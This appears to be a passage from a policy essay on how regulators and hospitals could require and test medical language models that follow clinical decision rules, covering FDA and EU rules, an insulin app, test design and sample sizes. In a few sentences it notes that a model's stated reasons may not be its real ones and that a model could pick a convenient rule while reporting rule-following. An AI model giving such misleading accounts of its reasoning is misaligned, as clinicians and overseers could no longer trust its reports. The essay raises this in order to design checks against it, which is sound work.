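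Device-like advice can be good advice. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose is a specific, time-critical directive that may save a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an opioid overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

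Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, not just on whether its answers resemble a device's output, and developers say their chatbots are not for diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, argues that FDA can infer intended use from other evidence, including how customers use a product and how the maker designed it. It concludes that ChatGPT Health is a device because the product lacks safeguards against people using it for diagnosis. But the same argument would cover any general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, so FDA would need some way to decide which chatbots count as devices.

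In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper measures risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Many devices might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A model could then depart from a validated rule and still meet the standard if the clinicians would have done the same.

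RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could still be months or years away.

### The European position

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also classifies software by its purpose and risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for suspected neck injuries could plausibly belong in class III whether or not it follows a validated rule.

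*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* adds that EU and UK rules require makers to demonstrate safety and performance, and to assess and validate changes. Makers must also define, estimate and monitor a device's risks, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this conflicts with a model's general capabilities. A model adapted to one medical task can still respond to countless others, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Blocking the Reflection* reports that by January 2026 only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, had device status in the EU.

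### An insulin app with a fixed protocol

One product on the US market, UpDoc, restricts its advice to a fixed protocol. It is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, and FDA cleared it in December 2025. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting doses. The patient then reports glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's plan.

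The company behind UpDoc says that a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. FDA's summary mentions only a "conversation service". It lists usability studies and software documentation but no clinical study, because FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an older insulin system. UpDoc also doesn't follow a validated decision rule in the strict sense, since each patient's plan comes from their own clinician. But it does show that a company can get FDA clearance for a system that separates the conversation from the calculation.

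### Four possible requirements

A regulator or hospital that wanted to go beyond current law could require a model to do one of the following:

- always follow the validated rule;
- run the rule in ordinary code wherever one exists;
- follow the rule, or state the departure and the reason for it;
- use any method, as long as patients do well.

If a model is required to **always follow the rule**, the evidence for the rule also applies to the model's advice. No comparable evidence exists for a model's own weighting of the findings, which can also change from one run to the next. A hospital could check compliance without waiting for patient outcomes. But rules can perform worse than doctors' judgement, and a model required to follow the revised Geneva score would reproduce that score's errors. It would also have to ignore unusual facts about a patient that the rule leaves out, even when they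 should change the decision. The requirement makes most sense for rules like the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which reduced imaging in a randomised trial without a missed injury.

**Running the rule in code** removes errors in carrying it out. Engineers can test all 384 combinations of inputs to the Geneva score in a moment, and the program will give the same answers next year. MedDEx's code chose treatment scenarios better than a small language model given the same facts. Hospitals already use such software. Glucommander, for example, calculates insulin doses with an algorithm that the FDA describes as deterministic and rule-based.

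Code still depends on having the right rule and correct values, as the NEXUS function's handling of missing findings showed. Requiring models to follow a rule "wherever one exists" is also a problem, because few rules have undergone impact analysis and the requirement would give the rest an authority that nobody has shown they deserve. The requirement would therefore need to set a minimum level of evidence for the rules it covers.

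A model that must **follow the rule or explain** can make justified exceptions, and the hospital can review the cases where it reports departing from the rule. FDA already recommends something close to this for the fourth criterion. However, as the planted hints showed, a model's stated reason may not be the real one. A hospital could reduce this risk by accepting only reasons that name a specific fact in the record, so that testers can delete that fact and see whether the advice changes.

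Judging only by outcomes is the most principled option, because rules are just a means of helping patients. It would let evaluators recognize a model that weighs findings better than the Geneva score does. But serious misses are rare, so collecting enough evidence takes many patients and a long time, and some of those patients are harmed in the process. Evaluators also can't tell from poor results alone whether the model misread notes or chose the wrong rule. Rule-following, by contrast, can be tested before anyone depends on the model's advice.

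These requirements are compatible, and combining them looks better than choosing any one. Code would calculate the result of each well-validated rule that applies, the doctor would see that result next to the model's advice, and the model would have to identify the fact behind any departure from the rule. The hospital would track outcomes for all patients for whom the model's advice differed from the rule's result. The main drawback is that a doctor who sees two conflicting answers may order the test to be safe, which could cancel the savings the rule was meant to bring.

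### Patients whom the rules do not fit

A requirement that models follow clinical decision rules has to account for patients with more than one problem. If a 60-year-old has chest pain two weeks after surgery, a low HEART score makes a heart attack unlikely but doesn't assess the risk of a lung clot, which the surgery raises. For tests, a workable policy is to apply every relevant rule and act on the most urgent result. Following every rule is harder for treatments because their recommendations can conflict. A heart guideline may favour a beta-blocker for a patient who also has asthma, while the FDA gives the example of software that warns against non-selective beta-blockers in asthma. A rule for a single disease can't settle that choice, so the requirement has to let the model depart from a rule and explain why.

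Rules for the same problem can also conflict, as the Canadian rule and NEXUS do for some older patients with neck injuries. If a hospital lets the model pick a rule case by case, the model can choose whichever one supports its initial answer and still report that it followed a rule. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which rule takes priority. It also needs someone to retire old versions of rules, or its code will keep calculating MELD-Na after the transplant service has moved to MELD 3.0.

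Some patients come from groups that were rare or absent in the derivation data. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 replies from a system used in African primary care. It describes one error in which the system flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres. A fixed rule can lead to the same kind of mistake. PERC counts any saturation below 95% as a warning sign, wherever the patient lives. Following it strictly could send more healthy people for tests in a high-altitude city, and only local validation would show how many.

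For many complaints, including many of those in CDR-Bench, no rule applies. A model required to follow rules may apply one anyway. For these patients, the model can only be required to report that no rule applies, and testers have to judge its advice against expert opinion or outcomes.

### An acceptance test for the five steps

A hospital could test rule-following before deployment by scoring each step separately. The following design is a sketch, not an existing standard.

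| Step | What the model receives | What it must return | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | A note that names no rule | The rule and its version, or "none applies" | Choosing a rule for a different problem |
| Check eligibility | The note and the correct rule | "Eligible", or the exclusion that applies | Applying the rule to an excluded patient |
| Extract the values | The note and the rule's items | A value for each item, or "not recorded" | Recording an unexamined finding as absent |
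| Execute the logic | The correct values and the rule's text | The score or result | A result that is too low |
| Give the advice | The note and the correct result | An action and its urgency | Advice less urgent than the result supports |

Testers give the model correct inputs at each step, so a mistake in choosing the rule doesn't lower its arithmetic score. They then give it the notes again and have it do every step itself. The model passes or fails on this complete run, and testers use the separate scores to find what to repair. If code executes the rule, they run the code at that step instead of the model.

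The test should include notes on patients to whom no rule applies, notes on patients whom the rule excludes, notes that omit a deciding finding, and pairs of notes that differ in one deciding fact. At least two clinicians should label every note before anyone sees the model's answers. If they can't agree on what "tender" means in a note, the test should accept both readings or drop the note.

FDA's discussion paper addresses some of the same issues. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get generative AI medical devices cleared, lists ten proposed benchmark elements in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They include knowledge of current guidelines, information gathering, quantitative analysis, and stability when testers repeat or paraphrase a prompt. As Innolitics lists them, none of the ten specifically tests whether the model used the rule that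 applies.

Separating the steps is useful because performance can differ sharply between them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, GPT-4o working alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of its replies but recommended the right level of care in only 64.7%. A test of diagnosis alone would have missed most of the wrong recommendations.

### How many cases the test needs

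Suppose the hospital wants to show that the model misses fewer than 0.5% of the cases in which the rule calls for action. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. With no misses in 600 cases, the upper limit is 3 / 600 = 0.5%.

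Small tests can't show that a model's error rate is low enough for deployment. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* tested several systems on 26 questions about hip replacement and found no major errors in the answers from the ChatGPT versions. The upper limit on their rate of major errors is still 3 / 26, or about 11.5%, and the paper rightly warns that its result doesn't show that any of the systems is safe.

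A test that allows no misses at all also rejects many good models. One with a true miss rate of 0.1% would fail it 45% of the time, simply because it is likely to make a mistake somewhere in 600 cases. Allowing a miss or two requires more cases but is fairer:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
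| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The cases have to be different patients. Running 60 notes ten times each gives 600 answers, but little evidence about how the model would handle a new note. The limit on the miss rate also applies only to the patients as a whole. If 60 of the 600 are pregnant, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate in pregnancy is below about 5%. Each rule also needs its own 600 cases, because following the HEART score correctly is poor evidence that a model will follow a rule for neck injuries.

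A program that recommends a scan for everyone would pass all of this, so the test also needs patients whom the rule clears. The hospital can tolerate more error for these patients. If a model recommends unnecessary scans for 5% of 400 such patients, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

Passing a rule-following test doesn't show that a model misses few diseases. NEXUS itself missed 8 of 818 neck injuries, or 1%, so a model that applied it perfectly would fail a 0.5% limit on missed injuries. Testing that limit requires 600 patients who had the disease. In the PECARN validation, 170 of 14,352 older children had a significant brain injury, so finding 600 would mean enrolling about 50,000 children. Rule-following can be tested with written cases alone, which is the main practical argument for testing it first.

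### Why a trial in use must follow

Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. In the African study, the system read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". A tester elsewhere would be unlikely to think of including that abbreviation. According to Lenz, the methods FDA is considering include shadow deployment, in which the system gives advice on current patients but no one acts on it. A few weeks of this would expose many local problems at no risk to patients.

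Testing whether a model follows decision rules would not show what clinicians do with its advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a cluster-randomised trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to the system's most serious alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these encounters. The trial found no evidence of a difference in correct antibiotic use, but the confidence interval was wide, ranging from about half the odds of correct use to one and a half times the odds.

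Fixed protocols need trials as well. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule-based voice assistant, with no language model, that adjusted insulin according to a protocol the clinician had approved. After eight weeks, 13 of its 16 users had reached their glucose goal, compared with 4 of 16 patients under usual care. The benefit was large enough to detect in a tiny trial, but the trial was too small to establish safety. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but with 16 users the true rate could still have been as high as 17%.

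FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this exchange because a study before launch covers only one version of a product, and because monitoring costs companies less. Monitoring catches failures that nobody foresaw, but it detects a missed fracture only after the patient has gone home, and only if someone connects the later diagnosis with the earlier advice. Lenz notes that FDA has been reluctant to make this exchange for other devices.

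### Why an update reopens the question

The results of a test or trial apply to the version tested. According to Covington, FDA expects a device's maker to evaluate the finished product. But many products will run on another company's model, which that company can change on its own schedule. FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes. Contracts could require notice of them, and Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night.

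Repeating the acceptance test is necessary, but each repeat is another chance for a version to pass by luck. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 600-case test. If a company releases twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The cases also lose their value once developers have seen them and corrected the model's answers, so the hospital needs a supply of new ones.

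Keeping the rule in code limits how much testing has to be repeated when the language model changes. The FDA approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes, such as adding languages or new ways of entering data, as long as the "deterministic insulin dosing logic" stays intact and every automated test passes. Replacing the language model in a system like this doesn't change the calculation, but the new model can still transcribe a glucose reading incorrectly or choose the wrong rule, so those steps need to be tested again.

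Not every update needs another randomised trial. A hospital could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand recent patients and compare their advice. If the advice differs for a handful of patients, clinicians can review each case. If it differs for hundreds, the earlier trial's results no longer apply to the product in use, even if both versions have the same overall accuracy, because the new version's errors may affect different patients.
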